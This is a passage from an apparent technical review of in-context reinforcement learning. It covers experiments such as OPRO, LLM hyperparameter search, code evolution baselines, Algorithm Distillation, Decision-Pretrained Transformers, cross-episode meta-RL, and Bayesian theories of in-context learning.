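Yang and colleagues plot the average score of each step's new instructions, not the best score so far, so resampling alone would give a flat line. They attribute the jumps in the curve to changes in the list of the top 20 instructions in the prompt. After the model finds a much better instruction, it writes similar ones, which gradually push the worse ones off the list. Once only good instructions remain, all eight new ones tend to be good, which is how imitating filtered successes improves a policy.

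The scores do contain information that the model could hardly work out from the wording alone. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8 percent on the test problems and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." scored only 49.4.

### Order, scores and examples

Yang and colleagues also varied the parts of the loop one at a time, on GSM8K and on a task about sports. They plot the results as curves averaged over three runs, so we can see which option did better but not by exactly how much.

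| What they varied | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the list | Lowest score first, highest first, random | Lowest first |
| Scores | Rounded to 100 levels, rounded to 20 levels, hidden | Shown |
| Example problems | 0, 3 or 10 | Some examples, with no reliable gain from 10 over 3 |
| New instructions per step | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | 8 |
| Sampling temperature | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 | 1 |

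The effect of order counts against the idea that the model compares the scores carefully. A list in random order contains the same instructions and scores as a sorted one, so a model that compared the scores would lose little. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model mostly writes text similar to whatever comes last in the prompt. Kwon and colleagues later measured such an effect when they moved a good program to the end of the prompt. The program that runs the loop sorts the list, which puts the best instruction last, where the model is most likely to copy it.

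Hiding the scores made the results worse, which suggests that the model used them. But the version with hidden scores kept the instructions in ascending order, so it still revealed their ranking. Suppose three instructions scored 61, 63 and 78. Without the numbers, their order still shows that the third is the best and the first the worst. The model loses only the sizes of the gaps, 2 points and 15. The program also still used the scores to choose the top 20 instructions. A version without any reward would have to hide the scores, shuffle the list and choose the instructions at random.

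The temperature results show that the loop also needs variety from outside the model. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, the model often repeated one instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 and 2, it more often ignored the list.

### What the model adds to the selecting program

In OPRO, the clearest sign that a model can use scores comes from a small numerical task. The model had to find the slope and intercept of a line from the pairs it had tried and the error of each. The program never showed it the formula. The starting guesses all lay between 10 and 20. When the correct slope and intercept were 36 and −1, GPT-4 found them after trying about 116 different pairs on average. It often continued a trend, for example by proposing (8, 4) after the error had fallen from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5).

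Copying good pairs would never take the search outside the starting range, so the model must have done more than copy. But a hill-climber that makes random changes could also leave that range, and Yang and colleagues compare the number of pairs tried only with exhaustive search.

The results depend heavily on the model. When the same program prompted each model for the shortest round trip through 50 cities, GPT-4's routes were 11 percent longer than the best possible, GPT-3.5's were 133 percent longer, and those of Google's text-bison were 220 percent longer. A simple rule that inserts the farthest cities first produced routes 9.8 percent longer than the best possible. Since the selecting program was the same, the models account for the differences in their routes, but those differences could reflect better knowledge of routes as easily as better use of scores.

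Yang and colleagues also asked the model for 50 instructions at once, without a loop. None beat the starting instruction, which scored 64.4 percent in this comparison. The loop reached 78.2 percent with about as many instructions. Plain resampling therefore doesn't explain the loop's gain, but the gain could come from keeping the best instructions, from showing the model the scored history, or from both.

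Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, tested five prompt-writing methods with the same selection program, which started from ten prompts, kept the best five at each step and ran for ten steps. GPT-4 wrote the prompts in every case. In the simplest method, Iterative-APE, the model rewords a kept prompt without seeing scores or mistakes, so only the program can learn from reward.

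Iterative-APE generally beat OPRO, and on many of the four tasks it matched the methods that analyse mistakes. In these tests, showing GPT-4 the scored history gave no improvement over selection and rewording. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OPRO, though, because the shared program tests roughly 100 prompts, while OPRO's own set-up tests up to 1,600. Ma and colleagues also point out that rewording keeps the search close to the best prompts, while OPRO lets the model write anything.

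In a second experiment, they changed the answers of the model under test, so that GPT-4 analysed mistakes the model had never made. The resulting prompts were about as good on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. GPT-4 tended to give similar advice whatever the mistakes were. As in Kwon's result with false rewards, the feedback seems to have mattered less than trying again.

### How much the first proposal achieves

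Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, kept the proposing model the same, Claude Opus 4.6, and changed the rule for keeping its proposals. The model read training logs and suggested new settings for a machine-learning program. The first rule was plain hill-climbing, which Li calls greedy. The second was simulated annealing, which always keeps an improvement and keeps a worse result with probability

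exp((*M*′ − *M*)/*T*),

where *M*′ and *M* are the new and old scores and *T* is a "temperature" that shrinks each round. In Li's main test, *T* began at 0.0005 and fell by 30 percent per round. A proposal that lowered the score by 0.0001 would survive with a probability of 82 percent in the first round and under 1 percent in the tenth. Accepting some losses early can help a search leave a dead end.

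The task was to tune 12 settings of a program that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. The score was the probability that the program ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.

| Method | Average score | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.9299 | 50 |
| Short version of OPRO | 0.9303 | 11 |
| Hill-climbing | 0.9314 | about 13 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.9313 | about 28 |
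| Three proposers in parallel | 0.9313 | about 33 |
| CMA-ES, a standard optimizer | 0.9317 | 50 |

The rule for keeping proposals made no visible difference, but this task leaves little room for one. Li warns that with three runs per method, differences below about 0.005 are not distinguishable, and all the scores in the table fall within 0.0018 of each other. By that standard, the 0.0011 gap between reading logs and reading a list of scores is also too small to support Li's claim that logs are better.

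On all four tasks Li tried, most of the gain came in the first round. When Claude tuned the further training of a small language model, the first round raised accuracy on held-out questions by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points and the second by 0.3 to 0.5. Before the first round, the model has no earlier proposals to learn from, only the starting settings and their logs, so the early gain must come from what it knows about tuning and what it reads in the logs. Two of three runs on an image task ended with identical values for all 16 settings. Li acknowledges that the experiments can't separate reasoning from memory of settings that usually work.

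An earlier comparison fits this pattern. In *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2023) gave models a list of settings and losses and asked for the next settings to try. After 10 trials, GPT-4 Turbo had beaten random search on 26 of 32 tasks, while one form of Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model from the results, had done so on 16. After 30 trials, the counts were 29 and 27, so GPT-4 Turbo's lead was larger when it had fewer results to learn from.

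Li's result shows that a more elaborate rule for keeping the better settings didn't help when the model's first guess was already close to the best it would find. It doesn't show that selection is unnecessary, because every version had some selection rule.

### Good optimizers stay close to what worked

In a larger study, *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the selecting program fixed and varied the model. They ran 15 models on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and finding equations that fit data. The program kept a pool of solutions, picked from the top 20 percent with a preference for higher scores, and asked the model for variations. Each run had 30 rounds of ten proposals, and two runs per model and task gave about 72,000 candidates in total.

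A model's skill without the loop, measured as the best of 12 direct answers, predicted only part of its final result. When searching for a route through 60 cities, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B started at about the same level. Gemini then improved steadily while its proposals clustered more and more closely around the good routes. Mistral kept proposing very different routes and gained little from them. Across all models, the novelty of the proposals did not predict success. Novelty raised the chance of an improvement only while the search stayed near the good solutions.

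How often a run improved on its own best score was the best predictor of its final score, and explained about twice as much of the variation as skill without the loop did. But the frequency of improvement and the final score are bound to be related, because a final score is the starting score plus all the improvements along the way, which makes the result less impressive.

The clustering is more useful evidence about how the model works with the program. Good optimizers make small changes to the solutions they are shown, which are good because the program selected them. We would expect this if the model is a skilled imitator and the program does the selecting, but a reinforcement learner would also stay close to solutions that had scored well. Hiding the scores from all 15 models would distinguish the two explanations, but the published analysis compares models and their trajectories under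 one set-up.

### Evolutionary code search against simple baselines

Evolutionary code search applies the same idea to computer programs. The system stores a population of programs, selects some as parents based on their scores and often their variety, and prompts a language model to modify or combine them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used this method to improve several mathematical bounds. Its success shows that the whole system works, but not that parent selection was responsible.

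Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with equal budgets in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Their first baseline samples many independent programs from the model and picks the best at the end. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch and then shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors before it writes the next batch. Neither baseline uses scores to choose what the model sees. The table gives the number of tasks on which each did at least as well as a purpose-built system.

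| Tasks | Budget | Purpose-built system | Independent programs | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Hard optimization problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On the hard optimization problems, a method with no memory beat an evolving population most of the time. In the competitions, independent sampling did worse, so seeing earlier programs seems to have helped the model there, but it only needed to see programs that worked, not the highest-scoring ones. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem because of the cost, so the narrow differences there could easily reverse with more runs.

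How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. With expert hints in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best-known result for packing circles into a square in all three runs, and without the hints in one of three. On another problem, every method had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered more functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

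They also found that the program can keep an attempt because of a lucky score. In one test, each method designed procedures for solving competition mathematics with a small model, and the program kept the procedure with the best score on a short practice exam. The chosen procedures' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points on a new exam, while the score of a simple majority vote designed by hand fell by about 5.

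The noise that Gideoni and colleagues measured implies that a score based on three rounds of the exam varies by about 2.2 points. Among 50 equally good procedures, the one with the highest score would then look about 5 points better than it is, which is roughly the extra loss. A model that later read those scores in its context would be learning from the same random variation.

### Same selector, same budget, with and without the scores

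The decisive test of what the model learns would hold the selecting program and the number of scored proposals constant, and compare runs with and without the scored history in the prompt. Two further runs would show which part of that history matters:

- The model sees the program's best attempts with their true scores.
- It sees the same attempts in random order, without scores.
- It sees the same attempts with the scores shuffled among them.
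- It sees no history, and the program only picks the best result at the end.

If the first version does best, the model uses the scores. If the first three do equally well and all beat the fourth, the model benefits from good examples, and the rest of the improvement comes from the program keeping the best attempts. If all four do equally well, the loop is a form of resampling that uses more computation than necessary.

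Ma's comparison of OPRO with blind rewording comes closest to this for the selector, since both methods used the same selector. For the history, an experiment in *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest. In its system, the model keeps written notes on its experiments and looks up old programs when it needs them. *LabBook* compares this system with simpler versions on nine programming tasks, with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 30 proposals each. A score of 1 is the best result any version achieved on that task.

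| What the model could use for each new program | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (best of 30 independent programs) | 0.873 | $0.118 |
| Its notes and the latest attempt | 0.906 | $0.148 |
| Its notes, the latest attempt and the highest-scoring one | 0.941 | $0.150 |
| Every earlier attempt with its results | 0.949 | $0.315 |
| Its notes, the latest attempt and any others it looks up | 0.998 | $0.140 |

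History clearly helped on average, but more than half of independent sampling's shortfall came from two tasks, placing 13 points in a plane and planning delivery routes. Independent sampling reached only about 67 percent of the best score on those two tasks and averaged 93 percent on the other seven. *OPT-BENCH* (2025) likewise found that most models improved more over 5 to 20 steps when they could see their history.

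Neither experiment shows whether the scores caused the improvement, because removing the history removes the old programs, their error messages and their scores together. A run that kept the programs but shuffled their scores would separate the effect of the scores from that of the programs.

More history isn't always better either. The version that showed every attempt cost more than twice as much as the full system and scored lower. *Tree-Structured Synergy of Large Language Models and Bayesian Optimization for Efficient CASH* (2026) reports a similar problem when a language model tunes machine-learning programs. When the prompt contained every trial, the mediocre ones diluted the useful ones. But a list of only the best trials left out how the search had reached them, which the model could have used to spot trends and avoid poor regions.

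### Is top-k selection filtered imitation?

Song and colleagues consider OPRO closer to filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates only successful attempts, than to reinforcement learning, because OPRO's program shows the model only the top-scoring attempts.

This description fits much of what OPRO does. The list improves because the program drops the weaker instructions, and the model then writes more like the ones that remain. Ma's result also supports this, since rewording good prompts without any scores worked at least as well.

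But OPRO goes beyond filtered imitation. The model is shown graded scores and prompted to write something new that beats them, whereas an imitator would only reproduce what it is shown. The filter also removes nothing for the first three steps, because the list starts with one instruction and grows by at most eight per step, so the model sees every attempt, good or bad. In the line-fitting task, GPT-4 proposed pairs well outside the range of those it started from.

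Song's exploitation instruction directs the model to the earlier answers with the highest reward. The main difference between the two systems may therefore be that the model picks the best attempts in Song's method, while a program picks them in the other. Song's method is more demanding because the model has to read the rewards correctly.

Song and colleagues also never ran their loop with the failures removed, so their results don't show that failures contributed anything.

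Failed attempts can be useful. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, a program for placing the 13 points crashed because it supplied nine limits for ten variables. The model corrected the mistake in its next attempt, and the best score rose from 0.883 to 0.894. A loop that kept only the top-scoring attempts would have discarded the one that crashed. But the model learned from the broken code and the record of why it failed, which gave it much more information than a score of zero alone would have.

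## Networks trained to do reinforcement learning in context

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network that gets better at a new task from one episode to the next while its weights stay frozen. No outside program sorts its history. In search loops, by contrast, the program running the loop does part of the learning. The network is a transformer, like today's language models, but it is tiny and was not trained on text.

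### Imitating a learner instead of an expert

Algorithm Distillation has four steps:

1. Take many tasks of the same kind and train a separate, ordinary reinforcement learning program on each one.
2. Save the whole record of each program's learning, from its first clumsy episodes to its last good ones, with every observation, action and reward.
3. Train one transformer to predict the next action in these records from the episodes before it.
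4. Freeze the transformer and put it in a new task with an empty context. Its own actions and rewards fill the context, and the oldest ones drop out when it is full.

The training in step 3 minimises

−Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> log P<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>),

where *n* runs over the records, *t* over the steps in each record, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the action the program took, *o*<sub>t</sub> is what it observed and *h*<sub>t−1</sub> is the history up to then. The formula is small when the transformer gives high probability to the actions that the programs really took. It contains no term for reward, so the transformer learns purely by imitation. But the players in the records keep improving. To predict the next episode well, the transformer has to work out how good the player has been so far and what a slightly better player would do.

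To test this reasoning, Laskin and colleagues trained a second transformer in the same way, but only on records of experts. They also compared both transformers with RL², a 2016 method that trains a network directly on its total reward over several episodes.

In most of the tasks, the player looks for something it can't see. In Dark Room, it starts in the middle of a nine-by-nine grid, receives only its own coordinates and has 20 steps to find a goal that earns a point. The goal stays in the same place in every episode of a task. In Dark Key-to-Door, the player must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. Watermaze replaces the coordinates with small images of a three-dimensional maze.

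The transformer trained on learning records improved within its context in all of these tasks. Its final performance matched that of RL² in the dark rooms and was within 13 percent of it in Watermaze. The transformer trained on experts failed to improve in most of the tasks. In another test, the researchers began the context with episodes from a half-trained player. The expert-trained transformer kept playing at about that level, while the one trained on learning records improved until it was nearly perfect. This improvement is hard to explain if a network only produces more of what is in its context.

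The transformer also learned faster than the programs it had imitated. One reason is that those programs ran many players in parallel. Each player learned from what the others discovered, so its own record shows faster progress than you would expect from the total amount of experience. The researchers also sped up learning deliberately by keeping only every tenth episode of 2,000-episode records. A transformer trained on the shortened records learned much faster than the original program.

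### Bandits with the good arms swapped

Laskin and colleagues also trained a network on records of the UCB rule playing ten-armed bandits for 100 rounds. The rewards were under odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time during training and under even-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in the test, so a network that had only learned to prefer odd arms would do badly.

Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB itself. RL² learned bandits like those it was trained on but handled the swap less well. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes Algorithm Distillation's result as the first remarkable case of such a network generalising beyond its training tasks.

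The test is somewhat easier than it sounds. If the 95 percent means that one training bandit in twenty had its good arm among the even numbers, then the transformer was trained on some of these bandits. The swap also doesn't change how the bandits work. A rule such as "keep pulling the arm that gives rewards" works for any arm number, so the result shows that the transformer learned something that doesn't depend on the numbers, but not how much of UCB, with its averages and uncertainty bonuses, it reproduced.

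### A learning algorithm or a rule for finding the goal?

In Dark Room, a much simpler procedure than reinforcement learning would produce the same curves. The tasks differ only in which of the 81 cells is the goal, so one reward in the context is enough to identify the task. The transformer could therefore return to the cell where an earlier episode earned a reward, and wander if none did.

This rule also explains why training on experts failed. Every expert goes straight to the goal, so the records never show what to do after an episode without reward. A transformer trained on these records probably walks to some cell, earns nothing and walks there again. Laskin and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of exploration in the expert records, an explanation consistent with either reading.

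One reply is that the other tasks are harder. Watermaze has image observations and infinitely many possible goals, and most of the key-and-door combinations in the tests were new, so the transformer is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But it could still solve both tasks by returning to where it had found rewards.

The effect of the number of training tasks supports the same conclusion. Transformers trained on 1, 9 or 18 of the key-and-door tasks did not learn in context, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best were trained on more than 1,200. A network trained on 18 tasks can memorise 18 pairs of locations. A rule that works for any pair, whether simple or sophisticated, becomes more useful than memorising only when there are many more tasks.

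Another objection is that the transformer could use only the episodes in its context, and it needed two to four of them to learn nearly perfectly. A few episodes are enough when one success reveals the answer, but in a large task with random events, the evidence would drop out of the context before the transformer could average it. Today's language models have much longer contexts, so the objection applies less to them than to the small networks of 2022.

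One could also accept that the transformer had learned an algorithm and not be surprised, because a good enough predictor of records of learning must be able to simulate a learner, at least roughly. On this view, the result shows that imitation can include imitating reinforcement learning, so the imitation and reinforcement accounts are less distinct than they first appear.

Training on one kind of task and testing on another with the same controls would decide the matter. For example, one could train a transformer only on Dark Room and test it on the key-and-door game, where the key earns 1 point and the door another. The simple rule would take the player back to the key in every episode, so the score would stay at about 1. A general learner would sometimes keep exploring after it had the key, find the door, and raise its score to 2. Apart from the swapped bandits, Laskin and colleagues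 tested their transformers only on new tasks from the family they had trained on.

The survey describes a similar suspicion that networks trained with the earlier methods, including RL², may match a new task to the most similar training task and act as if they were in that one. Later networks generalise more widely, and the survey lists the reason as an open problem.

### What a trained network stores and computes

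High scores can come from either a general procedure or a shortcut, so Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, examined the network's computation. They used a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a relative of Algorithm Distillation that learns to predict the best action in a task from a history of play in it. Their three-layer network trained on five-by-five grids with a hidden reward and on tree-shaped mazes. A random list of ten numbers represented each location, and the researchers drew new lists for every test so that the network could not recognise places from training.

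The network reached nearly its best score in the grids after a single reward in its context. Q-learning, trained to convergence on the same experience, did much worse. When its context showed only a roundabout path to the reward, the network took a shortcut in more than 60 percent of tests, compared with 2 percent for a player choosing at random.

Fang and Rajan looked for the two standard ways of solving such tasks, which are learning the value of each location (how much reward to expect from there) and planning a route step by step. In the tree mazes, they could read values from the network's activity only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide a player through the maze. In the grids, they could read values everywhere, but these matched straight-line distance to the goal better than they matched the true values. Planning requires information about the places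 along the route, yet the network still chose correctly when the researchers blocked its access to that information at the moment of decision.

The network solves each task differently. In the grids, it arranges its memories into a map, works out the direction from its current position to the goal and steps that way. In the tree mazes, it marks the remembered moves that lie on the path from the entrance to the reward. If its current position is on that path, it follows the marks, and if not, it goes back towards the entrance. Going back works because going deeper is the right move in only 6 of the 127 places in the maze.

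The network does much of this work before it has to choose. As it reads the history, it adds intermediate results, such as the marks on the path, to its stored representation of each earlier move. A language model may likewise store a useful calculation about reward in its representation of an old attempt, where a test of only the final answer would miss it.

These procedures are real learning, since they work with new rewards and new codes for every location. But they rely on facts that hold across the training tasks. For example, walking toward the goal would fail in a grid with a wall across the middle. A different training method can produce a more familiar algorithm. When Wang and colleagues trained transformers to estimate values instead of choosing actions, the transformers learned to do temporal-difference learning. The procedure a network learns seems to depend heavily on its training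 tasks and objective.

### Llama 3.1 on Frozen Lake

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, instead of training a network from scratch. They trained it on recorded games from 250 maps of Frozen Lake, a grid game in which the player must reach a goal without falling into holes, and used a version of Q-learning as the training objective. Unlike Laskin's records, these were shuffled, so they showed no steady improvement that the model could imitate.

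The researchers then froze the model and gave it 50 new maps, three to five tiles wide and high, whose layouts it could learn only by playing. It reached the goal in about 10 percent of the early episodes and 90 percent of the later ones. On maps of six or seven tiles, larger than any in training, it improved less.

The rise from 10 to 90 percent overstates what the model learned in context. A program chose all the moves at random at first and gradually handed control to the model over the first 20 episodes, so a player with a fixed, decent policy would also have scored better as the random moves disappeared. Another experiment gives stronger evidence of learning. When the researchers changed the map without warning at episode 30, the score fell and then climbed back to almost its earlier level. The random moves had ended by then, so they don't explain the recovery unless the researchers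 restarted them for the new map.

The model could also combine parts of different episodes. On each of ten maps, its context contained two crossing paths, only one of which led to the goal. The model had to start on the path that missed the goal and switch to the one that reached it, and it did so on all ten maps. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that imitating high-return episodes generally can't do this, but methods like Q-learning can.

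Exploration was still the model's main weakness. Without the random moves at the start, the model settled into poor routes. Even with them, most failures came from walking the same loop until time ran out. Training did not reward the model for gathering information in one episode that would help in a later one. Rentschler and Roberts suggest changing the reward to encourage this.

### Paying a language model for its later attempts

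Two groups have since trained language models this way. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at each task. After each failure, the model wrote a reflection that it could read before trying again. For an action in attempt *n*, the training used the return

*G* = *g*<sub>n</sub> + Σ<sub>m>n</sub> γ<sup>m−n</sup> *g*<sub>m</sub>,

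where *g*<sub>n</sub> is the reward from that action to the end of its own attempt, *g*<sub>m</sub> is the total reward of a later attempt *m*, and γ was 0.6. Suppose the model spends its first attempt looking around, fails, and then succeeds for 1 point. Ordinary training gives the first attempt's actions no credit, while this method gives them 0.6.

The table compares it with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods by the percentage of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts.

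| Task | Training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | Ordinary | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Across attempts | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Ordinary | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | Across attempts | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | Ordinary | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | Across attempts | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

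In MineSweeper, when the model trained across attempts failed a board on its first attempt, it solved it on the second or third 54 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the other model. It also did worse on the first attempt, as one would expect if it was giving up some early reward for information.

However, success within three attempts counts a board as solved if any attempt solves it, so the score can rise just because the attempts differ. If all boards were equally hard, three independent tries at 44.1 percent each would solve 82.5 percent of them. Jiang and colleagues also found that ordinary training made the model play almost the same way every time, while their method preserved more variety. So the table can't show whether the model learned from earlier attempts or just played differently each time.

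Their comparison of memories gives more evidence about direct ICRL. When the context held only the raw attempts, the trained model solved 34.8 percent of the Sokoban tasks, fewer than after ordinary training. With only its reflections, it solved 56.4 percent. Reflections alone also worked better than the two together in all three tasks. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that a written reflection removed most of a model's copying.

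In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the raw history and left out a separate reflection step. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. The reward was the number of wins in three episodes of the same game instance. They then tested the model on two new games, Maze, where the player sees only the neighbouring squares, and Mastermind, where the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses.

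| Wins in the third episode (%) | Untrained | Trained on single episodes | Trained across episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22 | 45 | 55 |
| Mastermind | 27 | 21 | 59 |

These scores are for the current attempt, so the gains can't come from resampling. The test games also have different rules from the training games, which makes this close to the test that Laskin's work lacked. Mastermind closely resembles one of the training games, Wordle, which also gives feedback on guesses at a hidden sequence. No training game closely resembles Maze, but most of the gain on Maze comes from single-episode training.

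Similarly, most of the increase in exploration came with ordinary training on single episodes. After losing the first episode in Maze, the untrained model visited an average of 1.6 new squares in the second, compared with 4.1 for the model trained on single episodes and 4.7 for the model trained across episodes.

A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the two games. When Lin and colleagues compared model sizes, though, they picked the version from each training run that scored best on the test games, which inflates the scores.

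Other groups train models on parts of the same skill. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Gemma 3 12B and Gemini 2.5 Flash learn to adapt to a teacher's comments over several turns, and the gains extend to tasks outside the training set. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trains one model to read how a second model performed and then write instructions for it. The reward is the second model's score when it repeats the same tasks with those instructions. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) is closer to Laskin's approach because it fine-tunes a language model to predict actions from histories of many tasks.

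### What carries over to models trained on text

Laskin's experiments show that a transformer with frozen weights can improve by trial and error, and that it can learn to do this by imitation alone. The architecture therefore does not prevent a language model from doing the same.

Ordinary training may not teach language models to do reinforcement learning in context. Laskin's transformer learned to improve in context only when its training records showed improvement. Much published text is more like the expert records, since it is finished work without the failed drafts. Some text shows people improving through feedback, such as forum threads in which someone repairs a program, but it rarely includes a score for each attempt. A model trained on such text might well be good at continuing from a decent attempt and poor at using a number printed next to it, which is roughly what Kwon and colleagues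 found.

After pretraining on text, current language models also go through reinforcement learning, usually with a reward for the current attempt. In Lin's experiments, training on single episodes doubled the third-episode score in Maze but lowered it in Mastermind, which suggests that such training helps models learn in context on some tasks but not others. How well a given model learns in context may depend on details of its training that its developer hasn't published.

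The experiments with language models also don't show whether the models respond to rewards or to other information in the history. In Maze, the player can see where it has been and whether it reached the goal, so the history would be useful even without a reward. Neither Lin nor Jiang reports a test with false rewards. Testing the same model with flipped rewards before and after training across episodes would show whether the training had taught it to use rewards. If it had, flipping the rewards should lower its performance much more after training.

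## Theory of acting on rewards as Bayesian inference

The Bayesian account explains why training on many tasks can produce a network that improves in context. During training, the network learns how common each kind of task is. It can then treat the history in its context as evidence about which of those tasks it faces. Researchers first worked out this idea for ordinary text, without rewards, and then extended it to decisions.

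### Inferring the concept behind a prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, assume that each training document has a hidden concept, which determines what tends to follow what. In a short biography, for instance, the nationality usually follows the name and the occupation comes after that. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the words it has already read. Its prediction for the next word *y* is then

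p(*y* | prompt) = Σ<sub>c</sub> p(*c* | prompt) · p(*y* | prompt, *c*),

where *c* runs over the possible concepts. The model weights each concept's prediction by how probable that concept is, given the prompt.

One of their prompts contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Suppose the model initially gives two concepts equal probability. Under the first, a nationality follows a name 90 percent of the time. Under the second, an occupation usually follows, and a nationality follows 10 percent of the time. Each example multiplies the odds of the first concept by 9, so after two examples they are 81 to 1, and the model continues with "Polish".

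Xie and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the model's predictions become as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows. The model must fit its training text exactly, and the prompt's concept must have occurred in that text. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not point strongly to a wrong concept. Each example must also supply more evidence for the right concept than the joins between examples can take away, since joins can create sequences that normal text would not contain, such as a biography that follows "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi". If an example favours the right concept by a factor of 20 and a join reduces the odds by at most a factor of 5, the odds grow at least fourfold per example, and ten examples multiply them by at least a million.

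The researchers tested the theory on about 10 million tokens of artificial text built from five concepts. Small transformers trained on this text became more accurate as the prompt contained more and longer examples. Transformers trained on only one concept did not, and neither did transformers prompted with concepts absent from training. Bayes' rule predicts the failure on new concepts, because no evidence can raise the probability of a concept whose prior probability is zero. But reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, although order should matter little to an ideal Bayesian.

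When a prompt contains attempts and scores, the hidden concept might be "the log of a player who is improving" or "answers with unrelated numbers beside them". But the formula only describes how the text is likely to continue. A model that correctly infers that it is reading the log of a mediocre player will write another mediocre attempt. To earn more reward, it also has to choose the best action in the task it has inferred.

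### Training a network to name the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added this step with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the kind of network that Fang and Rajan later took apart. Its training works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random from a large collection, such as bandits with five arms.
2. Collect a record *D* of play in that task. The play can be entirely random.
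3. Look up the best action in the task, *a*<sub>best</sub>, which is possible because the task is simulated.
4. Train the transformer to predict *a*<sub>best</sub> from the record.

The training minimises

−Σ<sub>j</sub> log *M*(*a*<sub>best</sub> | *s*, *D*<sub>j</sub>),

where *M* is the network, *s* is the current situation and *D*<sub>j</sub> contains the first *j* steps of the record.

Although nothing in this procedure teaches the network to explore, it matched UCB and Thompson sampling over 500 rounds on new five-armed bandits. Lee and colleagues also tested it on goals absent from training in a version of Dark Room, the game with an invisible goal. When its context held random play that had earned 1.1 points on average, the network earned 61.5, whereas a network that imitated its context would have stayed near 1.1.

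The training objective explains both results. A network that minimises it perfectly gives each action the probability that this action is the best one, considering the record:

*M*(*a* | *s*, *D*) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> P(τ | *D*) · P(*a* is best in task τ).

Here τ stands for a task, not a trajectory. Posterior sampling, the general form of Thompson sampling, draws one task from the learner's current belief P(τ | *D*) and plays the best action for that task. It therefore chooses each action with the same probability as the network. When the record is empty, every arm is equally likely to be the best, so the network gives them equal probability, and a program that samples from those probabilities will try all the arms.

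Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence for tasks with many steps, where the network and a posterior sampler produce every sequence of actions with equal probability. Their theorem requires the following:

- The network fits its training distribution exactly, for every possible record.
- Whoever chose the actions in the training records knew no more about the task than the records show.
- In tasks with many steps, the network also sees what it has done so far in the current episode. A posterior sampler keeps the same drawn task for a whole episode. Without this information, the network would in effect draw a new task at every step, and it might walk towards one possible goal and then turn towards another.

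The exact fit is the hardest condition to meet. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the network trains on records of play by a random policy or another algorithm, but in use it reads records of its own play. It may predict well on the training records and badly on its own. To address this, they let the partly trained network produce two-thirds of the records in the later stages of training.

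### Why a posterior sampler is a reinforcement learner

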